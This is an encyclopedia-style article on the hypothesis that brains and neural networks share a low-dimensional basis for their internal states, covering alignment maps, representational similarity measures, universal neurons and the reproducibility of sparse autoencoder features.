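# The cognitive universality hypothesis: whether different minds and machines share one low-dimensional basis for their internal states

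## What the hypothesis claims

The cognitive universality hypothesis is an informal claim about how minds and machines hold information. Any system that processes information, such as a brain, a neural network or a pocket calculator, passes through internal states that carry content, such as the number it is adding or the object in front of it. According to the hypothesis, a few coordinates are enough to describe that content, the same coordinates work for other systems whatever they are made of, and what a system does to its content corresponds to an operation on the coordinates.

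No paper seems to have introduced the name "cognitive universality hypothesis", but similar hypotheses have been published. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) disputes a position it calls Universality, which holds that brains and artificial networks all converge on the same internal structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) collects evidence that independent embeddings of text, images, sound and brain recordings share one geometry. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a picture or some other item.) This is the closest named hypothesis, but it does not require the shared geometry to be low-dimensional, or operations to carry over along with the states.

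### States, maps and bases

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and at any moment each neuron holds one number, its activity. To study these numbers, researchers usually pick a single layer and list the activity of every neuron in it, which Quanta Magazine (2026) compares to taking a snapshot of one brain region. They treat the list as a vector, an arrow in an abstract space with one dimension per neuron, which means many thousands of dimensions in a modern model. The list is the network's internal state. For a brain, the entries could be the firing rates of cells, and for a calculator, the contents of its registers. A system's state space is the set of all states it could be in. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function that assigns such a list to every input.

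Suppose a toy layer with two units is in the state (3, 1), which is three steps along the first axis and one along the second. The two axis directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), form a basis, meaning that every state in the space can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the state's coordinates. Other bases work equally well. With the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same state is 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), so its coordinates become (2, 1) even though the state itself is unchanged.

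A linear map is a function between such spaces that preserves sums and multiples: adding two inputs adds their outputs, and doubling an input doubles its output. Rotations and stretches are linear, but squaring every entry is not. Comparing two systems always requires some translation between them, and linear maps are the simplest kind. Ramidi and Scharp point out that running the same embedding algorithm twice on the same data gives a vector for "cat" that points in a different direction each time, because every run starts from random numbers. A simple transformation still relates the two sets of vectors. Comparing the raw lists entry by entry would miss this relationship, so researchers first fit an alignment map, a function that translates the states of one system into those of another or into a common space.

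Two systems can "share a basis" in two senses. They may share a subspace, a set of dimensions they have in common after translation, within which the choice of axes is arbitrary. Or they may share privileged axes, single directions that recur from system to system. Bereska and Gavves (2024) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that privileged axes could arise because typical networks pass each unit's activity through a non-linear function, which sets the units' own directions apart from all others. Even then, content need not line up with the units. On the linear representation hypothesis, which Bereska and Gavves think the evidence largely supports, a feature is a direction in the space and usually mixes many units. A layer can also hold more features than it has units by using directions that are nearly at right angles. The claim that systems share axes is thus much stronger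 than the claim that they share a subspace, and evidence for a shared subspace does not support it.

The dimension of a space is the number of directions in its basis. A layer of 4,000 units has a 4,000-dimensional state space, but if the states that occur all lie on a plane, two coordinates are enough to locate any of them. "Low-dimensional" means that locating the states that occur takes far fewer coordinates than the full space has dimensions.

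### The formal version

Let $A$ and $B$ be two systems with state spaces $S_A$ and $S_B$. The hypothesis posits a common space $Z$, whose dimension is far below the number of units in either system, and two alignment maps, $f_A: S_A \to Z$ and $f_B: S_B \to Z$. Whenever the two systems hold the same content $c$, in the states $a_c$ and $b_c$, the maps agree:

$$f_A(a_c) = f_B(b_c).$$

That covers states at rest. Now take an operation $T$, such as adding four hours to a time. Write $T_A$ for what $A$ does to its states in carrying out $T$, $T_B$ for what $B$ does, and $T_Z$ for a single operation on $Z$. For every state $s$ of $A$ and every state $s'$ of $B$,

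$$f_A(T_A(s)) = T_Z(f_A(s)), \qquad f_B(T_B(s')) = T_Z(f_B(s')).$$

The commuting condition requires that operating and then translating give the same result as translating and then operating, using the same $T_Z$ for both systems. Real systems are noisy, so in practice the two results need only match to within a stated error.

Neither the shared reference space nor the commuting condition is new. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) also maps each model into a shared reference space and translates between any two models by composing maps. Ten models need ten maps this way, rather than the ninety needed if every ordered pair had its own. The commuting condition is familiar from research on causal abstraction, which studies when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. In *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), the condition applies to interventions, which are deliberate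 changes to a variable. Intervening on the detailed model and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then making the matching intervention on the summary.

The equations alone are too easy to satisfy, because they all hold if the maps send every state of both systems to a single point of $Z$, whatever the systems do. The maps must therefore preserve the distinctions between the contents that the claim is about. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) includes a requirement of this sort in its definition of a map from a network's states to an algorithm's states. The map must reach every state of the algorithm, which rules out the collapse to a point. The investigator should also fix a restricted family of maps in advance, since a sufficiently flexible map could do the computation itself.

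### Ten o'clock plus four hours

Suppose system $A$ stores the hour as an integer from 0 to 11, with 0 for twelve o'clock, and system $B$ stores it as the angle of a pointer, in degrees clockwise from twelve. Let $Z$ be the plane of a clock face, with the first coordinate running towards twelve and the second towards three. The map $f_B$ sends an angle $\theta$ to the tip of the pointer, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Each hour spans 30 degrees, so $f_A$ sends the integer $h$ to $(\cos 30h^\circ, \sin 30h^\circ)$.

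To add four hours, $A$ adds 4 and subtracts 12 if the result exceeds 11, and $B$ turns its pointer by 120 degrees. In $Z$, this operation rotates the plane by 120 degrees.

Suppose $A$ starts at ten o'clock. If $A$ adds first, it computes 10 + 4 = 14, subtracts 12 and stores 2, which $f_A$ maps to 60 degrees. If $f_A$ translates first, it maps 10 to 300 degrees, and the 120-degree rotation takes this to 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60. In coordinates, the rotation moves the point (0.5, −0.87) to (0.5, 0.87). $B$'s pointer also moves from 300 degrees to 60.

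The condition would fail with a badly chosen $Z$. If the hours lie on a straight line and the operation is "shift by four", then starting from 10, translating first gives 14 but operating first gives 2. The two routes disagree for every starting hour from eight onwards. Whether the condition holds can also depend on which operations are allowed in $Z$. Doubling the hour takes 10 to 8, and doubling the angle takes 300 degrees to 600, which is 240 degrees, or eight o'clock, so the two routes agree. But doubling an angle is not a linear map of the plane, so if only linear operations are allowed in $Z$, doubling does not carry over. The correspondence covers only the states both systems can hold, so it leaves out states of $B$, such as the pointer at half past ten, that match nothing in $A$.

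Rotations of this kind appear in trained networks. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized language models store numbers as generalised helices, curves shaped like a spiral staircase, and add them using the Clock algorithm.

### Five claims in one

The hypothesis bundles together five claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
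|---|---|---|
| The systems share states | A map fitted on some inputs predicts one system's states from the other's on new inputs, well above a chance level suited to the size of the systems | Capable systems differ in regular, repeatable ways that more data and training do not remove |
| The states share a basis | One map per system into a single space serves every pair; on the strong reading, the same individual directions recur | Each pair of systems has something in common, but no set of coordinates serves them all |
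| The basis is low-dimensional | A few coordinates capture nearly all of the shared variation, and their number levels off as inputs become more varied | The number of shared coordinates keeps growing with the variety of inputs or the size of the systems |
| Operations carry over | Changing a state in one system has the effect that the shared coordinates predict, and likewise in the other | The same change, made by way of the shared coordinates, has different effects in the two systems |
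| The substrate does not matter | The other four claims hold between brains and machines, or between unlike architectures | The mismatch follows the material or architecture even when inputs and tasks are the same |

Bosch and colleagues argue that existing evidence refutes the claim that different systems share their internal states. They reason that if all good systems converged on one representation, the remaining differences would be noise, with each system wrong in its own way, but the differences they find are systematic. Most classically trained vision networks recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely more on overall shape. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, which suits an animal that feeds on flowers. These examples are evidence against the claim that capable systems share all their states, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they share some. Bosch and colleagues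 grant that all animals may represent certain basic features, such as the presence of a solid obstacle.

Evidence on operations differs because it requires interventions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes the standard one, the interchange intervention. In the clock example, a researcher would run a network on "ten o'clock plus four hours" and on "seven o'clock plus four hours", then copy the part of the state that supposedly stores the starting hour from the second run into the first. If the claimed correspondence is right, the first run will now produce eleven. If it still produces two, the network was not using the copied part for the starting hour, and the correspondence has a counterexample.

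Any of the five claims can be true while another is false. For example, one system might record colour and shape, another colour and size, and a third size and shape. Any two of these systems share a coordinate, but no coordinate is common to all three, so their states match pair by pair without a universal basis. Bosch and colleagues call this partial alignment and expect this outcome.

Sharing can also fail for a purely geometrical reason. Suppose a system $C$ stores the hour $h$ as a pointer at $150h$ degrees instead of $30h$. The twelve hours still have separate positions, so $C$ holds the same content as $B$. Adding hours is still a rotation (four hours turn the pointer by 600 degrees, which comes to 240), and $C$ adds just as reliably. But no linear map takes the positions of $B$'s pointer to those of $C$'s, so the two systems have no basis in common if only linear maps are allowed.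 Something similar happens in trained networks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the elements of various groups, a task of which clock addition is a simple case. The networks all turned the elements into matrices and multiplied them, but the family of matrices, and so the basis, varied with a network's random starting point. The representations could still be low-dimensional. In the network the researchers studied most closely, the internal table for the 120 rearrangements of five objects used 17 of a possible 120 dimensions.

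Neither low dimensionality nor sharing implies the other. A thermostat and a bathroom scale each store one number, but the two numbers are unrelated. Two exact copies of a network share all their dimensions, however many their states fill. Systems can also have the same states but different operations. A counter that stores the hour as $A$ does, but stops at 11 instead of starting again from 0, turns ten plus four into eleven, while $A$ gives two. Conversely, the commuting condition can hold even when $Z$ keeps almost none of the content. Suppose $Z$ records only whether the hour is odd or even. In both $A$ and $B$, adding an odd number of hours flips the record and adding an even number leaves it unchanged, so the condition holds.

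The first four claims could all be true among artificial networks but false between networks and brains. Even if they are true of both, Ramidi and Scharp raise the possibility that the shared structure reflects something particular to human brains and surroundings, because every data set so far comes from people on Earth.

### Neighbouring hypotheses

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer what networks compute. They usually use "universality" to refer to features and circuits, where a circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all networks with similar training. Weak universality is the claim that networks follow common principles but implement them with different features and circuits, depending on incidental factors such as the random seed. Chughtai and colleagues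 took their results as compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. The strong form comes close to the claim that networks share privileged axes, but neither form implies that there are only a few shared coordinates.

In the Platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues propose that as networks grow more capable, their representations converge on one statistical model of the reality behind the data, whether the data are pictures or text. They compare networks through kernels, tables of how similar each network's states are for every pair of inputs. Two networks count as aligned when their tables are similar, even if the networks have different axes or many of them. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, reanalyse the alignment figures and defend a weaker, "Aristotelian" version. The Platonic hypothesis explains convergence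 by the reality behind the data, but the cognitive universality hypothesis does not need this explanation, since two systems could share a basis for other reasons. The Platonic hypothesis also leaves out operations. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have examined it for static images and text but have hardly begun to study how states change in response to actions.

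According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, as described on the LessWrong forum's page *Natural Abstraction*, the information about a system that matters far away from it has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. For example, a tyre's pressure summarises the motions of all the air molecules inside it. The hypothesis predicts that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn roughly the same summaries. If this is true, the structure of the environment would help to explain why minds share low-dimensional content, and *Natural Latents* gives conditions that guarantee translation between two agents' concepts. However, the hypothesis only concerns which summaries minds use, so two minds could still store the same summary in quite different geometries.

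A universal computer can run any program, given enough memory and time, so it can imitate any other computer's behaviour. This does not imply that two such machines share any internal state when each runs its own program. Stephen Wolfram remarks in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that there would be little to discuss about larger minds if the question were only about computation in general.

Psychologists and anthropologists use "universal" for what all human beings have in common. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists music, language, ownership and the use of fire among the traits found in every known population, and adds that shared environments may explain part of the pattern. *Beyond Newton* (2024) argues that most cognitive research assumes such universals, despite half a century of criticism and counterexamples such as literacy. These debates are about which traits and abilities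 humans share, and two people who share an ability such as language could still encode it in different coordinates.

### What would follow for interpretability

If the hypothesis held, researchers could use tools built on one system to read the states of another. Suppose they have trained a probe, a small classifier that picks out some content from a system's states, on system $A$. If the probe works on the shared coordinates in $Z$, they can use it on $B$ once they have fitted $f_B$. Low dimension makes $f_B$ easier to fit, because a linear map from 4,000 units to ten coordinates has only 40,000 numbers to estimate, against 16 million for a map between two layers of 4,000 units. Transferring a method of control requires more than a working probe, which does not establish that $B$ operates on the shared coordinates in the same way as $A$. Only if it does will a change that makes $A$ behave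 differently have the corresponding effect in $B$.

Much of the field's strategy depends on how far universality holds. Chughtai and colleagues write that if it holds, what researchers learn from small models will transfer to the large ones in practical use. Otherwise, researchers should focus on automated methods that work directly on the models of interest. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that universality would also help theory, because behaviour common to many systems should depend on features they share and so allow a simpler description. They caution that nobody fully knows in which settings representations converge, or how far, and that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how similarity is measured.

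A transferable probe would still have two limits. Someone has to understand the first system, and Bereska and Gavves warn that the features networks share may not be concepts people would recognise. A probe that works on the shared coordinates would also miss any content specific to $B$, because $f_B$ discards whatever in $B$'s states $Z$ does not represent.

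## When two sets of internal states count as the same

Whether two systems share their internal states depends on which alignment maps the investigator permits. Almost no two systems match if their states must be identical lists of numbers, but almost all do if any relabelling of states is allowed. A comparison is invariant to a transformation if applying it to one system's states leaves the result unchanged. Calling a structure "invariant" across brains and networks is therefore meaningless without specifying the transformations.

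### From identical units to any one-to-one map

Let $X$ be a table of states with one row per input and one column per unit, and let $Y$ be the same kind of table for a second system that received the same inputs. The strictest standard is $Y = X$, entry for entry, which requires matching units to respond to the same inputs with the same strength. Two copies of one network meet this standard, but two networks with different random starting points fail it even if they have learned the same thing, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary.

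A slightly looser standard allows reordering, $Y = XP$, where the matrix $P$ shuffles the columns but preserves each unit's tuning, meaning its pattern of activity across inputs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling a layer's units along with their connections does not change what the network computes. If the units output zero for negative inputs and copy positive ones, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the output unchanged. This is a good reason to compare units by correlation, which ignores each unit's scale.

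Rotation, $Y = XQ$ with $Q^{\mathsf T}Q = I$, preserves the distances and angles between states but not the tuning of single units, since each new unit can be a mixture of all the old ones. (The condition on $Q$ also allows reflections and reorderings.) *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains why this change in tuning could be harmless. A two-layer network without non-linear functions computes $W_2W_1x$. If a matrix $O$ rotates the first layer's output, the second layer can undo the rotation, because $W_2O^{-1}OW_1x$ is the same function. A single unit in such a network could therefore represent anything. The cancellation generally fails when a function such as "set negative values to zero" acts on each unit between the rotation and its inverse.

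An invertible linear map, $Y = XA$, may also stretch and skew the space. It can change distances and angles, but states on a common line or plane stay on one, and the number of dimensions stays the same. Any content that can be read from $X$ with a weighted sum can also be read from $Y$ with one. Finally, an arbitrary one-to-one map preserves only which inputs the system distinguishes. Under this standard, the clock that stores the hour at $150h$ degrees matches the one that stores it at $30h$ degrees, although no linear map relates them.

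On this scale, sharing privileged axes is the stricter sense of "sharing a basis", because the units of the two systems must match after reordering and perhaps rescaling. Sharing a subspace requires only that the states match under a rotation or another linear map.

Researchers disagree about which differences to ignore when comparing two sets of internal states. One argument for ignoring any invertible linear map is that a network's next layer can undo it. If the states are multiplied by $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$, the output stays the same. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, accept this but reject the conclusion. Training makes progress first along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different starting points tend to agree on which directions those are. A score that ignores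 how much the states vary along each direction rates two networks that agree only in their highest-variance directions the same as two that agree only in their lowest-variance ones. Kornblith and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring rotation and uniform scaling, which multiplies all states by one number, but not linear maps in general.

### The main measures

Representational similarity analysis compares the relations between internal states instead of the states themselves. The idea goes back to Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who asked people in 1970 to judge how similar the shapes of American states were, once from the names alone and once from drawn outlines. The two sets of judgements agreed closely. Shepard and Chipman argued that things with similar shapes need only have similar internal representations, a correspondence they called a second-order isomorphism. The internal representation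 of a square, on this view, need not itself be square.

In the version that neuroscientists took up in 2008, the researcher computes the distance between a system's states for every pair of inputs, does the same for the other system, and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(\{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\}_{i<j},\ \{\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\}_{i<j}\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the state for input $i$. The correlation usually compares ranks, so the score ignores any distortion that keeps the distances in order. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the method ignores rotation if the chosen distance does. Straight-line distance qualifies. Another common choice, one minus the correlation between two states, does not, because it subtracts each state's average over the units and so depends on the units' own axes.

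Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a close relative. After subtracting each unit's average over the inputs from its column, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert M\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The numerator adds up the squared overlap between every unit of one system and every unit of the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that comparing the two tables of similarities between inputs, $XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $YY^{\mathsf T}$, gives the same number. CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling, and the two systems may have different numbers of units. Because the overlaps enter squared, a few directions of large variance can decide the score and hide disagreement in all the others. The score is also statistically biased when units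 far outnumber inputs, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a corrected version.

The Procrustes distance looks for the best rotation explicitly. It scales both centred tables to the same overall size, rotates one to lie as close as possible to the other, and measures what is left:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\left\lVert \frac{X}{\lVert X\rVert_F}-\frac{YQ}{\lVert Y\rVert_F}\right\rVert_F .$$

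The distance is 0 for a perfect match and at most $\sqrt 2$. Unlike CKA, the rotation $Q$ translates each state in one system into a state in the other. It gives no information about single units, because $Q$ can mix them freely.

Linear regression allows more. It predicts each unit of $X$ as a weighted sum of the units of $Y$ and reports the share of the variance it explains:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_B\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}.$$

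The direction of the regression matters because, if $Y$ holds everything in $X$ and much else, $Y$ predicts $X$ perfectly but $X$ predicts $Y$ badly. Regression is also useless with too few inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same result for every full-rank table with at least as many units as inputs, so it cannot distinguish tables that match well from scrambled ones. They add that some networks have layers with more units than the training set has examples. Testing the regression on held-out inputs avoids this false match, but only if there are enough inputs to fit the map.

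Mutual nearest neighbours, the kind of measure that Huh and colleagues rely on for the Platonic hypothesis, look only at each state's immediate surroundings. For each of $n$ inputs, the researcher lists the $k$ inputs whose states are closest in each system and counts how many appear on both lists:

$$m(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Two systems can score perfectly while placing whole groups of inputs in quite different arrangements, provided that every input keeps its neighbours.

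### Three states, rotated and stretched

Suppose a system with two units holds the states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) for three inputs. Rotating them by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). Stretching the second coordinate of the original states tenfold gives (1, 0), (0, 10) and (1, 10). The measures compare the original states with each new set as follows.

| Measure | After the rotation | After the stretch |
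|---|---|---|
| Entry-by-entry identity | No match | No match |
| Correlation of best-matching units | 1.00 for one unit; the other has only a sign-reversed partner | 1.00 for both units |
| Representational similarity analysis (ranks) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a match) | 0 | 0.57 |
| Linear regression, $R^2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=1$ | Full match | Full match, apart from one tie |

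Before the stretch, the distances are 1.41 between the first two states and 1 for each of the other pairs. Afterwards they are 10.05, 10 and 1. The first two states are still the farthest apart, so the rank correlation stays high, but the ordinary correlation is only 0.50. Two laboratories that both report "representational similarity" could therefore publish very different figures for the same data.

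The stretch hardly changes which states are nearest neighbours. The state (1, 1) starts out equally close to the other two and ends up closer to the second, but the nearest neighbour of each of the others stays the same. The stretch affects CKA and Procrustes, but the unit-by-unit correlation is still perfect because it ignores each unit's scale. A 90-degree rotation is an unusually easy test for unit-by-unit correlation, since it only swaps the two units and reverses the sign of one. After a 45-degree rotation, the best correlations fall to 0.87 and 0.50, although CKA is still 1.

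The perfect regression score, however, is uninformative here. With an offset, a linear map can turn any triangle into any other, so regression would return 1 even if the labels of the three inputs were randomly shuffled. Adding a fourth state at (0, 0) makes the score informative. Regression still returns 1 for the stretch, but swapping the states (1, 0) and (1, 1) lowers the score to 0.5.

### Shared axes or only a shared subspace

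Most of these measures ignore rotation, so they cannot settle whether two systems share axes or only a subspace. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tests two hypotheses about networks with different starting weights. The arbitrary basis hypothesis holds that they arrive at similar subspaces with randomly rotated axes, while the convergent basis hypothesis holds that the tuning of individual units recurs as well. The researchers compared single units across networks while gradually rotating one network's axes from their original position towards a random one, which would make no difference if the axes were arbitrary. The original axes matched better than chance across a range of architectures and training sets, which favours the convergent hypothesis. But the effect could still be weak, and the answer looks different when one asks how many units recur.

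For language models, the classic count comes from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They took five copies of GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, that differed only in their random starting weights, and ran 100 million tokens of text through each. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) For every neuron $i$ in one copy, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four. High-dimensional data contain strong correlations by luck, so they repeated the search after randomly rotating each layer of the other model, and subtracted the result:

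$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big).$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with an actual neuron, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a direction in the rotated layer. They called a neuron universal if this excess was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. By this definition, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 were universal, or about 1.3%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model, and 4.16% in the smallest GPT-2.

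The few neurons that recurred were unusually easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter, one fired when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text. Others had recognisable effects on the output, such as making the model less likely to predict a year. Gurnee and colleagues chose favourable conditions, using the same architecture and training data, to get a rough bound on what more dissimilar models would share. Their result is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks share a complete set of axes. The networks could still share subspaces, however, since the other 95% or more of the neurons could be different mixtures of the same content.

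Early results from vision models were more encouraging. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares eight models, including image generators, a classifier trained with labels and models trained without any. Two neurons count as a pair if each is among the other's five most correlated partners over a set of generated images. The resulting dictionaries typically held around 50 concepts, such as contours, noses and the colour red. The researchers used the pairs to translate between models. They adjusted an image generator's picture until the generator's neurons matched the activity of their partners in a recognition model, which turned a dog into a cat in the same pose. Yao and Feucht point out in *Universality* (2024) that this kind of convergence is stricter than the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns only the similarities between inputs.

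*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) has since counted Rosetta neurons in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. It matched models of similar size from different families and kept only pairs of neurons that were each other's best match. The number of pairs grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total falls by about 60%. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so a weakly correlated pair could qualify. But untrained networks produced few matches, and only about 20 to 100 pairs remained after the researchers shuffled one model's activity across the text.

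To explain the trend, Dravid and colleagues assume that a network has more features to represent than neurons to hold them. The feature of rank $r$ has importance $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$, and $s_r$ measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. A network of $N$ neurons has a limited budget of cleanliness, so it maximises

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r\le\kappa N,$$

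where $\kappa$ is a constant. The best allocation gives clean neurons to the most important features and leaves the rest in mixtures that vary from network to network. The number of clean features grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, so the observed exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. The model also predicts that shared neurons become purer with size, and the measurements agree. One shared neuron in a model of 6.9 billion parameters picked out JavaScript functions from a mixed collection of code almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and completeness) of 0.98. A JavaScript-related neuron without a partner scored 0.09. The derivation assumes, however, that all the networks have the same ranked list of features, so it explains which shared features end up in single neurons and gives no independent reason to think that the features are shared.

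Evidence from brains points to stronger alignment of axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites a finding by Khosla and colleagues that brains and vision networks can agree in their native axes, with similar tuning in single units, filters or voxels. A voxel is a small block of tissue in a brain scan. Its signal averages over many neurons, so agreement between voxels establishes privileged axes for patches of cortex but not for individual cells.

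*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports a weaker effect in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. Individual coordinates there have similar tuning in independently trained models, but they fall much further short of the best attainable alignment than the native axes of human perceptual cortex and vision networks do. The researchers suggest a gradient, with sensory systems strongly aligned and language closer to mixed tuning.

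It is puzzling that coordinates of the residual stream recur at all, because no non-linear function acts on the stream unit by unit to distinguish its axes. The researchers leave open whether the stream inherits these axes from the layers that write into it. For units that do have such functions, *Contravariance Theory* proves that if small enough networks match linearly on a hard enough task, their single units must match too. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) reaches a related condition from the theory of efficient codes. If the units' tuning curves differ enough from one another, any rotation of them would make the code worse.

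### Features from sparse autoencoders

Single neurons may be the wrong place to look for shared axes, since most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover cleaner axes from the mixture. It is a small network that learns to copy a model's states through a wide middle layer in which only a few units may be active at once. Each middle unit $i$, called a feature, has a direction $e_i$ in the model's state space, and the autoencoder rebuilds a state as a weighted sum of those directions:

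$$\hat h=b+\sum_i z_i e_i,\qquad \text{with most } z_i=0.$$

If a model had one correct set of features, two autoencoders with different random starting weights should find it. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same states in the same order. They then paired the features one to one in the way that maximised the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. They counted a pair as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights, which detect the feature, and the decoder weights, which write it back. This threshold is fairly generous, since it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, but random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart.

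For a layer of Pythia-160M, the autoencoders shared only 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features appeared in only one of them. Many of these features had explanations that predicted well where they would be active, so an interpretable feature is not necessarily reproducible. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder divides the space of states in a useful way but does not provide a universal list of what the model represents.

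The percentages depend heavily on the method. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counts only pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours with a similarity of at least 0.7, and finds that between 1.1% and 3.9% of features match across random seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that an average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. About half of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The usual type of autoencoder at the time of these studies keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. An older type, which penalises activity instead, had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the states less accurately.

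Gerasimov and colleagues also studied the features that failed to reappear in another run. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words. Although their individual directions changed from run to run, the subspace they spanned in one run was a good approximation to the subspace in another.

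The researchers showed how this can happen using artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 100 known features. Of these, 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 were crowded into a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but a feature from the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing. Many different sets of directions describe a crowded plane equally well, and each run finds one of them.

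In GPT-2, however, the unstable features occupied around 60% of the available dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap considerably. The better evidence is that a subspace from another run explained the unstable features nearly as well as one from the same run. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way. As a control, they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Stable features largely disappeared, which suggests that those in the trained model reflect something it learned, but automatic explanations of the features could still score well.

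Longer training helps only up to a point, since the unstable share in the same study levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. With less data, an autoencoder can reconstruct well before its features are stable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens from the same model, Gemma 2 2B. For one common type of autoencoder, reconstruction was close to the reference after 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features passed the 0.7 test. After 50 million, 29% did. These figures may overstate the match between independent runs, because two of the paper's three example pairs have the same index number in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely unless both had started from the same random weights.

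Lan and colleagues (2024), cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the spaces spanned by autoencoder features remain similar across language models. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, identified corresponding features in models of different architectures. The first result supports a shared subspace, and the second suggests that at least some axes recur. But a low rate of one-to-one matches between two models would not by itself show that the models differ. If two autoencoders trained on identical states of Llama 3 8B agree on only 30% of their features, a 30% match between Llama and another model would be no lower than the match between Llama and itself.

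## Whether separately trained networks converge

Individual neurons and autoencoder features recur only partly across separately trained networks. The networks might still arrange the same inputs in the same way, which is all the claim of shared states requires.

### Vision models against language models

Huh and colleagues support the Platonic hypothesis with two comparisons. The first covered 78 vision models that differed in architecture and training method. Some were trained on photographs and others on computer-generated pictures, and one had random weights. The researchers ran 1,000 photographs of places through every model and measured how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours each pair of models had in common. They also tested each model on 19 image-classification tasks, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score. Models that solved many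 tasks shared more neighbours with one another than models that solved few did.

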